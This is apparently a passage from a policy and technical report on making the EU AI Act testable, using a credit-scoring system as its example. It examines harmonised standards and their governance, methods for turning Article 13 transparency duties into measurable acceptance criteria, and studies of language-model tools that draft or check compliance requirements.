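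Escher and colleagues also describe legal scholar Harry Surden's theory that a program can model an area of law if officials have so little room for choice that outcomes are predictable. If Surden is right, Article 14 could become easier to test once authorities and courts have decided enough cases, even if its wording stays the same. But this may not happen. Courts had already interpreted "undue hardship", and the law students still could not put it into code without narrowing it.

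### The case for open wording

One reason for legislators to prefer words such as "effectively" to numbers is that technology changes. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that general words have an *open texture*, meaning they apply clearly to familiar cases but uncertainly to unfamiliar ones. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart thought lawmakers could not avoid this, because they cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not decided what they want in situations they never imagined.

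The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. If the Act had included an exact test for explaining a credit score, the test might have suited a statistical model with a few dozen inputs but been useless for a language model that reads an applicant's bank statements. This is a good reason to keep exact tests out of the statute, but a weaker reason not to write them at all, because a regulator can revise a technical document much faster than a legislature can amend a law.

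Legislators also have to cover very different situations with the same words. *Rules versus Standards* (1992), by the legal scholar and economist Louis Kaplow, compares two ways of doing this. A *rule*, such as a 55 mph speed limit, settles in advance what people may do. A *standard* in this legal sense, such as a ban on excessive speed, leaves the question to whoever judges the case afterwards. Rules cost more to write, because someone has to investigate and decide the matter beforehand. Standards cost more to follow and enforce, because everyone concerned has to work out what they require in each case. Rules are therefore the better choice when similar situations come up often.

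By this reasoning, a single pass mark for all high-risk AI would be a mistake, but a pass mark for consumer credit scoring alone might be worthwhile. Many banks score loans in similar ways, so an authority could work out a criterion and save each bank the effort. It would have less reason to do so for unusual software that controls one city's water supply.

The third reason for open wording is that companies can satisfy an exact test without achieving its purpose. If the law required a loan officer to spend 60 seconds on each application, a bank could disable the approval button for 60 seconds while the officer did something else. An authority enforcing a duty of effective oversight could object that nobody was reviewing the applications. This is a good argument against replacing the general duty with an exact test, but a weaker one against adding an exact test as a minimum while the general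 duty continues to apply.

Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), who had earlier run the speed-limit experiment, argue in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that lawmakers wrote some laws on the unspoken assumption that officials would be lenient. Software removes this leniency because programmers have to make every decision about context in advance. The researchers accept that automation can make enforcement more consistent and reduce abuses of discretion. They propose that officials who automate one part of the process should deliberately preserve human judgement in another. For example, a financial supervisor could use a program to check a bank's logs and have an examiner judge how well the loan officers review applications.

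Hartzog and colleagues' concern about leniency matters less for testing a product than for punishing a driver, because a vendor whose system fails a test before sale can repair it and retest it. An exact rule can also include some leniency. The red-light cameras in their own example often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.

Critics of open wording reply that it lets a company justify almost anything afterwards. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant". If a bank's officers overrule 20% of the scores, the bank can cite this as proof that oversight works. If they overrule none, it can say that they checked every score and found the model accurate. An auditor who hears either explanation only after seeing the result will find it hard to refute. If the bank had promised beforehand that its officers would catch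 90 of 100 hidden errors and they caught only 70, the auditor could show that it had missed its target. Langer and colleagues add that the uncertainty also harms companies that want to comply, especially small ones that cannot afford a compliance department.

A scoring system that gives officers no way to disregard or reverse a score breaches Article 14, whatever explanation its maker offers, so "virtually any" is an overstatement. Courts can also enforce open-ended wording, as the Dun & Bradstreet case showed. But the Court of Justice did not clarify "meaningful information" until about six years after the first Austrian ruling, and few companies can wait that long to learn whether a design complies.

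A legislature should therefore not fix the pass mark for every system in a statute, as defenders of open wording argue, but someone has to fix it before the test, as their critics argue. A regulator, a standards body or the vendor itself can do so by writing dated criteria under the general duty, provided an authority can reject criteria that are too weak.

### What practitioners report

People who have to apply the AI Act describe similar difficulties in interviews, although the studies are small. *Solutions & Challenges of AI Practitioners in AI Act Compliance* (Lawo, Neifer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with seven AI practitioners in Germany, all men and self-described experts. The interviews took place in July and August 2024, around the time the Act entered into force. One practitioner, who worked for an IT company with more than 100,000 employees, complained that the Act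 does not state what qualifications an overseer needs. He could not tell whether the job meant working round the clock or looking at a report on Mondays.

A product manager at a large retail software company expected two companies to assess the same facts differently. An auditor can check whether a system keeps logs or has a stop button, so he overstated the problem when he said that the Act, as worded, "can't be checked at all". The Act also gives market surveillance authorities the task of checking compliance, though he thought it gave nobody that task. He had a stronger case when he complained that nobody had specified what they would audit.

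Of the fifteen professionals in Ireland and the UK whom McCormack and colleagues interviewed, ten said they had to take outside suppliers' compliance on blind faith. A bank that buys a scoring system is in much the same position if it sees only the vendor's declaration. Five interviewees were confused about how the AI Act would affect them. Two mentioned financial pressure on auditors to approve compliance, and two wanted certificates to rest on quantitative checks.

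Lawo and colleagues cite more favourable findings from a study by Liebl and Klein. Most practitioners in that study considered record-keeping, human oversight and technical documentation manageable, although fewer than a quarter thought that most of the Act's requirements were straightforward. This does not necessarily contradict the interviews. A company may find human oversight manageable because it can appoint an overseer and write a policy, without knowing whether the overseer would notice a wrong score.

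In a 2023 competition at the University of St. Gallen, interdisciplinary teams judged whether real AI systems complied with the Act. Lawo and colleagues report that developers there faced high expectations for explainability and fairness but had no robust methods for meeting them.

Some of the companies in the German interviews had begun to fill the gaps themselves, for example with flowcharts that showed whether the Act covered a particular process. An interviewee from an industry association recommended that companies first help standards committees finish their work as quickly as possible and deal with internal compliance afterwards.

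## What technical standards add to the law

The industry interviewee wanted companies to help the standards committees. These committees are writing *harmonised standards*, European technical standards that the Commission requests to support a law. If the Commission accepts a finished standard, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard has a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities must treat its system as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Standards could therefore supply the pass conditions missing from the AI Act. By early December 2026, however, the Commission had cited only one standard for the Act, on how providers manage quality. The standards on logging, transparency and human oversight are still drafts.

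### From the request to the presumption

Since 1985, EU product laws have set "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards, according to a European Commission reply to the European Ombudsman. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, before the AI Act was final, and replaced the request in 2025 with a version that matched the adopted text. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, including some outside the EU, such as the UK and Türkiye. The Commission asked them to cover ten subjects, including logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and quality management.

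JTC 21, a joint committee of the two organisations, writes the drafts. Experts from companies, universities and civil society join it through their national standards bodies. Seven Commission officials have registered as observers. They attend meetings and explain what the Act requires, but they have no vote and do not write the text.

CEN and CENELEC open each draft to public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national standards body. The members then hold a formal vote, and the organisations ratify and publish the standard. Publication has no legal effect under the Act, so a vendor that follows a standard as soon as CEN publishes it may build a better system but gains no presumption of conformity.

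The Commission then reviews the standard against a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The text must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. Its tests must be reproducible and allow people to verify compliance objectively. Together these two criteria come close to the definition of an executable criterion, so the Commission expects standards to have a precision that the Act lacks.

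If the Commission is satisfied with a standard, it adopts a decision listing it. The presumption of conformity starts on the day the standard's reference appears in the Official Journal, as shown by a decision on digital product passports adopted in July (European Commission, 2026). An annex to each standard matches its clauses to the articles they are meant to cover, and the presumption covers only those articles. Parliament or a Member State can still object after the reference is published, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

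The presumption shifts the burden of proof away from the vendor. Suppose the financial supervisor doubts that loan officers can properly oversee the credit-scoring system. If the vendor had followed a cited standard on human oversight, the supervisor would have to prove that the system falls short of Article 14. Without such a standard, the vendor has to demonstrate compliance by its own methods, which the supervisor may not accept.

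### The state of the standards in December 2026

Sources give different dates for the quality management standard, EN 18286, because they describe different events. CEN's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), records that the approval vote closed on 11 June 2026. It gives 4 August as the publication date but still has the status "Not Published", so that date was probably a forecast. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, already listed EN 18286 as published in July. *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch*, from the German site Dr. Datenschutz, also places publication in the summer.

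The European Parliament's research service instead gives October 2026, which fits the standard's citation in the Official Journal. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), the Commission announced on 19 October that the Journal had published the reference to EN 18286. CEN therefore published the standard between mid-June and early August, and the presumption of conformity began in October.

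| Standard | Subject | State | Presumption of conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in summer 2026, cited in October 2026 | Yes |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Under development | No |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Under development | No |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Under development | No |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging (international standard) | Under development | No |

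"prEN" marks a draft European standard. The Luxembourg portal listed the last four as under development in July, and the Parliament's research service reported in October that every harmonised standard for the Act except EN 18286 was still under development. ISO/IEC 24970 comes from an international committee, so it would give a presumption of conformity only if it became part of a European standard and the Commission then cited that standard.

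Many companies already follow ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The Commission examined whether the standard could satisfy Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system, and concluded that the two differ fundamentally in what they mean by "risk" and in what the management system is for. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore does not give a vendor a presumption of conformity with Article 17, although the vendor may be able to reuse much of the paperwork.

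The Commission first asked JTC 21 for the standards by April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025, but the committee delivered none by either date. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it was concerned by the delay and had urged CEN and CENELEC to act. CEN and CENELEC's news item *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that the Commission called the standards "long-overdue" and that the two bodies had introduced measures to speed up the work.

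CEN issued the draft of EN 18286 for public enquiry in October 2025, and the standard was cited about a year later. At the same pace, any standard that enters public enquiry after December 2026 would arrive too late for the credit-scoring duties, which start in December 2027. The Commission can write its own "common specifications" if standards are missing or inadequate, but in its reply it said that it had no plans to do so and that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance would help the vendor choose its tests but would not shift the burden of proof.

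For now, the credit vendor can rely on EN 18286 for only one part of its conformity assessment, verifying its quality management system. It has no cited standard for judging whether the scoring system itself meets the requirements for logging, transparency and oversight. The gap affects providers of biometric systems more, because without such standards they must undergo assessment by a notified body.

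### Requirements for a process and requirements for a result

Standards can require an activity or a result. A logging standard, for example, might require the vendor to decide which events to log and to document its reasons. A vendor could then pass by logging only when the software starts and stops, as long as it documented why. If the standard instead required every score in the log to have a model version and a time, a vendor with gaps in its log would fail, however well it had documented its reasons. China's labelling standard requires a result of this kind for the height of a label.

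EN 18286 mainly requires organisations to carry out certain activities. The October 2025 draft has clauses on identifying the applicable legal requirements, determining the stages of a system's life cycle, verifying and validating the system, managing changes and reporting serious incidents. An auditor can check that the credit vendor has a validation procedure and used it on the current version of the model. But the standard is meant for organisations of every size and sector, so it could hardly contain an accuracy figure suitable for consumer loans. The vendor still has to choose the metric, the test data and the figure that counts as good enough.

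The draft defines effectiveness as the "extent to which planned activities are realized and planned results are achieved", so whether a vendor is effective depends on what it planned. Suppose one vendor plans for loan officers to catch 60 of 100 hidden errors in a trial, and they catch 62. Another plans for 95, and its officers catch 90. By this definition the first vendor has been effective and the second has fallen short, although the second vendor's officers caught far more errors. The definition applies to quality management and does not settle what "effectively" means in Article 14.

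Even so, a planned result is useful to an auditor, because the vendor cannot change its target after the trial. If the vendor set a target of 60, the supervisor can argue that this is too low under Article 14. The vendor then has to defend its choice, because EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity only for quality management.

The Commission's checklist also states that requirements should concern the design and properties of the product rather than the company's competence or resources. The draft EN 18286 fits this criterion poorly because it has clauses headed "Resources" and "Competence". This is hard to avoid in a quality management standard, because Article 17 itself regulates how the provider's organisation works. The drafts on logging, transparency and human oversight fit the criterion better, because the articles they support mostly concern the system.

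Those drafts may still leave the pass marks to providers, partly because a single catch rate would not suit all high-risk uses, whether it was set in a standard or in the Act. The committee could set one measurement method for all providers and let each choose its own pass mark, or it could write a separate pass mark for each use, which would take longer.

The other reason is that the checklist's requirement to leave no room for arbitrary choices can conflict with its requirement to avoid interpreting the law. If the committee required reviewers to catch 90 of 100 errors, it would remove an arbitrary choice, but a critic could object that it had interpreted the word "effectively". To avoid this objection, it would be safer for the committee to require each provider to set and justify its own figure.

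The Commission had seen problems of this kind in early drafts. In February 2025, about a dozen of its officials reviewed all the drafts against the checklist. One of the main problems they found was the level of detail in the technical requirements.

### Who writes the standards and who can read them

In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and open the minutes and working documents to the public. The complaint matters for testing because vendors that help write the pass conditions in a committee still have an interest in making them lenient.

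The Commission replied that the work needs technical knowledge from industry and that companies are the main users of the standards. It rejected the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to its own expert groups because they would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. It also cited a survey by the committee's inclusiveness group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

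The survey is weak evidence against the complaint. An independent expert may be a consultant with industry clients, and the complainant wanted such ties disclosed. The Commission has no official statistics to check the result against, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

A headcount is also a poor measure of who has time to draft. In slides for a January 2026 event of CEN and CENELEC (2026), the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) complained that only "professional" standardisers have the resources to take part. Votes go through the national bodies, and ETUC does not have an expert in each of the 34 countries. It can issue a formal opinion on a standard, but it said this right has "limited teeth".

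There is better evidence that other groups have some influence. An association of small businesses leads the working group responsible for quality management, risk management and conformity assessment, and a consumer organisation has experts in every working group. The EU also pays for such groups to take part. ETUC receives an average of €366,000 a year and the consumer organisation €1.37 million, though these sums must cover their work on all standards, from toys to AI.

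Outsiders have difficulty judging any of this because confidentiality requirements apply to all ongoing drafting projects (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025). Under the code of conduct, participants may not reveal who said what without consent, unless it is in the official minutes. CEN and CENELEC answered that every draft goes through public enquiry, and that for AI they had done more than usual to inform people, with a dedicated website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers.

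Finished standards can also be hard to access, because the standards bodies sell them. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned the Commission's refusal to give two non-profit organisations copies of harmonised standards, finding an "overriding public interest" in disclosure (Euronews, 2024). The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law, but argues that a standard becomes part of the law only when the Official Journal cites it.

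By that reasoning, anyone can now ask the Commission for EN 18286, but not for working papers on human oversight. A journalist or someone refused a loan could read the rules for the vendor's quality management without buying them. Requesting a copy is still slower than opening a web page, and *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, an opinion from the EU's advisory committee of employers, unions and civil society groups (EESC), calls for easier public access.

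The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the complaint on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration, according to the case summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026). She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more. But she stressed that procedures for designing such important measures must be transparent, and made several suggestions.

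Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) publicised her request that the Commission use the means it has to encourage the standards bodies to be more open. The Commission had earlier replied that CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose rules of procedure are an internal matter. But the Commission has some influence over them. It gives them grants for work on AI standards, and its request for the standards already obliges them to report every six months on how they have involved small companies and civil society.

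## Turning a transparency clause into acceptance criteria

Until the Commission cites a standard on transparency, the credit vendor has to write its own acceptance criteria for Article 13. In *Translating EU AI Act Transparency Requirements into Software Engineering Specifications*, Almentero, Sousa and colleagues (2026) describe a five-phase process for doing this, using a credit-scoring system only as an illustration. They have not yet tried the process with practitioners.

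### The five phases

In the first phase, an analyst splits Article 13 into separate duties. Almentero and colleagues identify nine. Six require the vendor to disclose information, such as the system's purpose and accuracy. The other three concern the system in use and require the vendor to help the bank interpret outputs, indicate when a person needs to step in, and support monitoring.

The second phase matches each duty to one or more quality characteristics in ISO/IEC 25059, an international standard that defines the qualities of AI systems. This gives lawyers and engineers a shared vocabulary. For example, the duty to help the bank interpret outputs maps to "explainability" and "understandability".

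In the third phase, the vendor turns each characteristic into a goal for its own product, such as "Explainability [Credit Decision Logic]". Almentero and colleagues call these *softgoals*, because a system can meet them to varying degrees. The first two phases would give the same result for any high-risk system, but from here on the vendor needs people who know consumer lending.

In the fourth phase, the vendor looks for conflicts by drawing a graph of the goals and marking whether each one fully enables, helps, hurts or prevents another. In the credit example, explaining the decision logic hurts the protection of the vendor's proprietary model, because a competitor could learn from the explanation how the model works. The graph only records the conflict. To resolve it, the vendor might disclose fewer factors or give banks the full list under a confidentiality agreement.

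The fifth phase sets a metric and a minimum value for each goal. A table then links each duty to its characteristic, goal and metric, so an engineer can trace an article of the law to a metric. The vendor still has to link the metrics to its code and tests.

| Duty | Characteristic | Metric | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help the bank interpret outputs | Explainability | Decision factors disclosed with their relative weight | 3 factors |
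| Help the bank interpret outputs | Understandability | Flesch reading-ease score of the guide to outputs | 60 |
| Describe accuracy and performance | Reliability | How often the vendor reports on performance | Quarterly |

The first row is easy to apply. The guide passes if it gives the weights as 35% for income, 25% for existing debts and 20% for late payments, but fails if it gives weights for only two factors.

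The Flesch score in the second row comes from a formula:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Higher scores mean easier text. A guide with 15 words per sentence and 1.55 syllables per word scores about 60. Any program that counts syllables the same way will get the same result.

Another, stricter metric requires the vendor to document 100% of the model's input features. An engineer can check the guide's list against the code and fail the guide if any feature is missing.

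### What a guide can pass without

Almentero and colleagues warn that their thresholds are illustrative and unvalidated, and they intend the metrics to show degrees of compliance rather than a pass or fail. A vendor that wants acceptance criteria therefore has to decide for itself to fail any guide scoring below 60, and justify that cutoff.

A bigger problem is that all the metrics except the Flesch score measure only whether something exists, how much of it there is or how often it appears. The metric for accuracy is the frequency of performance reports, so a vendor that publishes a false accuracy figure every three months passes. Rerunning the accuracy test would expose the false figure.

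The minimum of three documented limitations has a similar weakness. A vendor that knows of ten can pass by listing the three least damaging, but if it knows of only two, it fails unless it finds a third.

The Flesch score measures a property of the text, but not its meaning. Suppose the system gives risky applicants high scores. "A high score means high risk" is then true and "A high score means low risk" is false. Both sentences have six one-syllable words and a Flesch score of 116, so a guide could get the scale backwards and still pass easily. The vendor could also raise the guide's Flesch score by deleting a long sentence explaining that the model ranks self-employed applicants less accurately. The formula's constants suit English, so a vendor selling to German banks would need a different formula.

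Another problem with the Flesch metric is that the final table of links omits it. The table links the duty to help banks interpret outputs only to the count of decision factors. An engineer who used the table to decide which checks to rerun after rewriting the guide would miss the readability check.

The list of duties depends on who reads the article, and Almentero and colleagues acknowledge that no second analyst repeated the extraction. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits Articles 8 to 15 by fixed rules. It takes the smallest numbered unit of text, divides it further if it contains more than one "shall", "must" or "may", and then removes permissions and passages that impose no duty of their own on providers or deployers. This leaves 87 requirements, 16 of them from Article 13.

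The difference between nine and 16 comes partly from how finely the text is divided, but the shorter list also omits some duties. It has no entry for the provider's contact details, performance on particular groups of people, or the system's hardware needs and expected lifetime, all of which are in the text of Article 13 published by the European Commission. It also includes a duty that Article 13 does not contain, that the system must identify itself as AI to the deployer. A vendor could meet every threshold on the list and still omit information the article requires.

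Schnitzer and colleagues also help explain why so many of the metrics count documents. Four raters sorted the 87 requirements into those that address a risk specific to AI, those that require a process and those that require documentation. They put 14 of the 16 from Article 13 into the documentation group. Their agreement across all the articles was substantial (0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), though all four worked at the same institution and had similar engineering backgrounds. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act in Agile Software Development* (2026), which assessed all 113 articles of the Act, also concluded that the Act's technical obligations are largely indirect and work through documentation and process requirements.

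The standard's table of contents (ISO, 2023) lists six AI-specific terms under product quality: user controllability, functional adaptability, functional correctness, robustness, transparency and intervenability. Almentero and colleagues also use explainability and auditability as characteristics from the standard, but neither is among the six. For accuracy, they chose "performance efficiency" and "reliability", but functional correctness looks like a better match.

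The standard's definition of transparency also uses a vague word. According to the reference page *ISO 25059*, transparency is the degree to which "adequate information" about the system reaches stakeholders. A vendor that maps "sufficiently transparent" to this definition has only replaced "sufficiently" with "adequate". ISO is also preparing a new edition of the standard, so the vendor may have to redo its mapping.

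### Testing whether people understand the instructions

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) notes that instructions for use are a familiar tool in EU product safety law. Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires them to be comprehensible to deployers and, where applicable, to contain the information deployers need to interpret the system's output. The most direct way to check this is to give the instructions to a deployer's staff, such as bank employees, and ask them to interpret some outputs.

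The vendor could replace the Flesch threshold with the following test. All the numbers are illustrative.

1. The vendor selects 12 outputs, each showing a score and its main factors as they appear on the loan officer's screen. Four of them involve a limitation that should change how the officer reads the score, such as a self-employed applicant.
2. Engineers write four possible interpretations of each output and mark the right one. They base the answers on measurements of the model, without looking at the guide.
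3. Twenty loan officers who have never used the system read the guide for 30 minutes. They keep it beside them while they choose an interpretation of each output.
4. The guide passes if at least 216 of the 240 answers are right, which is 90%, and at least 16 of the 20 officers interpret each output correctly.

The answers must come from the model because the guide may be wrong. If the guide has the scale backwards, officers who follow it will choose the wrong interpretations and the guide will fail. The same officers would all pass if the engineers copied the answers from the guide.

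The minimum for each output prevents a high overall average from hiding a serious misunderstanding. Suppose all 20 officers misread the self-employed applicant's score but get everything else right. Their 220 correct answers out of 240, about 92%, meet the overall target, but the guide still fails the minimum for that output because nobody understood it.

A second group of officers should answer the same questions without the guide. If they also get 90% right, the questions were too easy or the screen is clear without the guide, and the result is not evidence that the guide works. If they get 50% right and the officers with the guide get 92%, the guide probably caused the difference.

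This criterion can be checked once the answer sheets have been collected. But another 20 officers might give different answers, so a result close to the target is weak evidence. The vendor could also choose easy outputs. A supervisor who suspected this could write 12 new ones and repeat the test.

The test takes 20 people about an hour each, while a program calculates a Flesch score in less than a second. The vendor could use the Flesch score to find new paragraphs that are hard to read, and the test with loan officers to decide whether a new version of the guide is ready for release. The vendor should repeat the test if a change to the model affects what its scores mean, even if the guide stays the same.

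The vendor can improve the criterion for decision factors without recruiting anyone. An engineer takes 1,000 stored applications, changes one input at a time by a fixed amount and counts how many decisions switch between approval and refusal. The guide passes only if it includes the three inputs that change the most decisions. This would catch a vendor that discloses income, debts and late payments but omits postcode, even though postcode changes more decisions than any of them. The test could still miss inputs that have a strong effect only in combination.

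### A catalogue of checks without pass marks

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) covers much more of the Act but in less detail. It groups the Act's duties for high-risk systems under 11 headings: seven from the European expert group's ethics guidelines, plus quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. It divides these into 48 smaller requirements and matches them to 66 verification activities.

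Each assessment activity has two labels. The first classifies it as a *control*, which examines procedures and documents, or a *test*, which examines how the system behaves. The second records whether it concerns the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product. An auditor can use these labels to see where evidence is thin. If a vendor's file contains 30 controls and no tests, for example, it may show that the company is well organised but provides little evidence of how the system behaves.

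Only 13 of the 66 activities are labelled as tests. Transparency has two tests and six controls. One test checks whether the system gives understandable explanations of individual outputs using a recognised technique. The other checks whether visualisation tools highlight the relevant regions of the input, which is useful for a medical scan but of little use for a loan application. The controls include checking that model documentation exists, that the system discloses its limitations and that it explains technical terms in plain language.

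None of the eight transparency activities has a pass mark. Two auditors checking the same guide for plain language could disagree, but they would agree on its Flesch score. Buscemi and colleagues deliberately left out pass marks because they want regulators and industry groups to add measures suited to each sector. The credit vendor could use the catalogue to find duties it has overlooked and write a criterion for each.

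The case study applies the catalogue to a system the Swedish vehicle manufacturer Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on the networks inside vehicles. For transparency, the engineers use SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to an output, to check what the model relies on. Documentation accompanies all the models. Other entries are still plans or instructions, such as a notice telling users that the AI is active, which is planned for "future deployments". The case study reports no results for the transparency checks and has no entry for plain language, so it shows how to organise the evidence but not what evidence would be enough.

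### Language models that write or check requirements

Both methods require an analyst to interpret the law, and researchers have begun using language models for some of this work. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) evaluates TERE4AI, an open-source tool that writes requirements for a particular system.

A script first divides the amended Act into articles, paragraphs and points. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, then extracts individual duties, permissions and exemptions, and a model from another developer, Claude Opus 5.5, checks them. When a user enters the address of a software project, the tool reads its documentation and proposes facts about the system, each backed by a quotation. The user can correct these facts. A fixed script then determines the risk level from them, and the language model writes requirements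 that cite the provisions they are based on.

The researchers ran the tool on software that ranks job applicants' CVs and software that analyses medical scans, and it produced 250 requirements. Five AI ethics experts rated a sample of 37 from Articles 9 to 15. A majority judged all 37 correct and complete, 36 specific to the system, and 35 clear.

The two requirements that the majority of experts did not find clear were both about Article 13 and were the longest in the sample, at 297 and 353 words. One expert advised splitting such requirements into "verifiable sub-requirements", as Almentero and colleagues do in their first phase. Some experts also noted that subjective wording made it unclear how much a developer has to do and how anyone would verify it. The requirements the tool produces therefore still need acceptance criteria.

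The high ratings are weaker evidence than they seem. The experts were not lawyers, and they judged completeness only against the provisions each requirement cited, so a duty the tool had missed could not lower the score. They also gave almost everything a 4 or 5 out of 5, so the scores don't show which requirements they considered better. A sixth expert, who returned only part of the ratings, rated 9 of 17 requirements below 4 for clarity. The researchers reported these answers separately, under a rule they set after the ratings came in.

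The most serious error an expert reported was that the tool turned an option into an obligation. For example, the Act lets some providers use a simplified procedure, but the tool gave a requirement based on such an option the priority "must". A small company that relied on that requirement could do unnecessary work. The second language model also checks the requirements automatically, and it rejected those for three of the 14 combinations of article and system in the sample. The majority of experts found nothing wrong with the nine requirements sampled from those three combinations.

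The researchers also had the second model rate the 37 requirements under the experts' guidelines. Its correctness ratings all matched the majority's, but a program that always answered "correct" would have done the same. Its clarity ratings matched 31 times, compared with 35 for a program that always answered "clear". The model rated both long requirements about Article 13 as clear.

In *Simplifying software compliance*, Sovrano, Hine and colleagues (2025) used language models to find gaps in existing documentation. They turned Annex IV and Articles 9, 13 and 14 of the 2021 proposal for the AI Act into a checklist of 65 questions, such as whether the documentation gives the system's accuracy for specific groups. They noted that the adopted Act would need six more questions. They then used IBM tutorials to draft documentation for two prototypes, a credit-approval system and one that predicts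 medical costs.

The study compared ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with DoXpert, a tool that first retrieves the paragraphs most relevant to each question and then has GPT-4 answer from them. The first task was to find what was missing from the drafts. For the credit system, DoXpert answered 83% of the questions correctly, GPT-4 71% and GPT-3.5 51%. GPT-3.5 did no better than a program that always answered "yes", because it rated every document fully compliant. In one answer, it wrote that the draft covered installation well but did not explicitly mention installation instructions.

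The researchers then filled many of the gaps, and the credit system's documentation grew from 10 pages to 21. Three legal experts answered the same 65 questions about the new version. DoXpert agreed with their majority on 63 questions, but a program that always answered "yes" would have agreed on 61. For the medical system, the figures were 55 and 53. The experts disagreed among themselves on about a fifth of the questions for the credit system and a third for the medical one, mostly about how much detail was enough.

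DoXpert's one error that matters for Article 13 was to report that the medical system's documentation gave accuracy figures for specific groups, when it contained only general fairness metrics. The tool also could not check whether the documentation was true. When it found no assessment of human oversight in the credit draft, the researchers added paragraphs describing several layers of oversight, and its answer changed to "yes". The system was a prototype built from tutorials, so that answer confirmed only that the paragraphs existed.

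GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models. But the TERE4AI study, which used recent models, had the same measurement problem. When nearly every right answer is "yes", a tool can score well without detecting anything. Researchers could avoid this by planting known faults. For example, they might remove the accuracy figure from half of a set of guides and count how many of the altered guides the tool identifies.

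Simpler tools cover less of what an engineer needs. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) found that nine of the checkers it examined covered the disclosure duties in Article 50, but only four covered record-keeping under Article 12.

### The parts of Article 13 that resist

Almentero and colleagues conclude that some of Article 13 remains "technically indeterminate" because it depends on where the system is used and how courts interpret the law. The vendor can often write a criterion for part of such a provision and leave the rest for a person to judge.

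The instructions must describe any "known or foreseeable circumstance" that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The vendor can test the "known" part by comparing the instructions with its own records. If a test report shows that the model wrongly refuses many applicants with less than a year of credit history and the instructions omit this, they fail. The "foreseeable" part has no such record to check against, so a supervisor can only argue, probably after something has gone wrong, that the vendor should have anticipated the circumstance.

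For entries that apply only in some cases, a criterion can require a dated decision on whether the entry applies, with reasons. For example, the vendor might write that it gives no accuracy figures by age group because the model does not use age. A program can confirm that this explanation exists, but a person has to judge whether it is adequate. This one is inadequate because a model that never receives an applicant's age can still be less accurate for young people, who tend to have shorter credit histories.

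The article also requires the information to be both "concise" and "complete". Adding an eleventh limitation makes the guide more complete but less concise, and the article has no rule for which takes priority. The test with loan officers can show whether a longer guide leads to more mistakes, but it cannot settle whether the vendor may leave out a rare limitation to make the common ones easier to find.

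The test covers interpretation, but Article 13 is also meant to let the bank use the output appropriately. Appropriate use depends partly on the bank, which might understand that the scores are unreliable for self-employed applicants and still refuse every self-employed applicant who scores below a certain level.

Sometimes the vendor lacks the information it is supposed to disclose. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into guiding questions. They chose a difficult case, a recruitment system built on another company's general-purpose model. The Act requires the model's maker to share some information, but Punzi and colleagues warn that the company building the high-risk system may still lack what it needs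 to demonstrate compliance.

The credit vendor would face this problem if it used another company's language model to read applicants' bank statements. It could measure how often the model misread a salary and put that figure in the guide, but it could not describe training data that the model's maker keeps secret. If the criterion required a full description of the training data, the system would fail whatever the vendor did. If the criterion made an exception for outside models, the bank would know least about the language model, which is also the part of the system the vendor understands least.

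## Recording what a system did and which version did it

The bank can learn from the instructions for use how the scoring system generally behaves. An inspector investigating the complaint from the applicant refused in March also needs a record of what happened to her application. That record depends on the logs that Article 12 of the AI Act requires.

### The logging duty

In the European Commission's text of Article 12, logs have three purposes: spotting risks and substantial changes, monitoring after the sale, and monitoring daily operation. All three concern the system as a whole. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, points out that a provider can log enough to serve them and still be unable to establish which step determined a contested decision.

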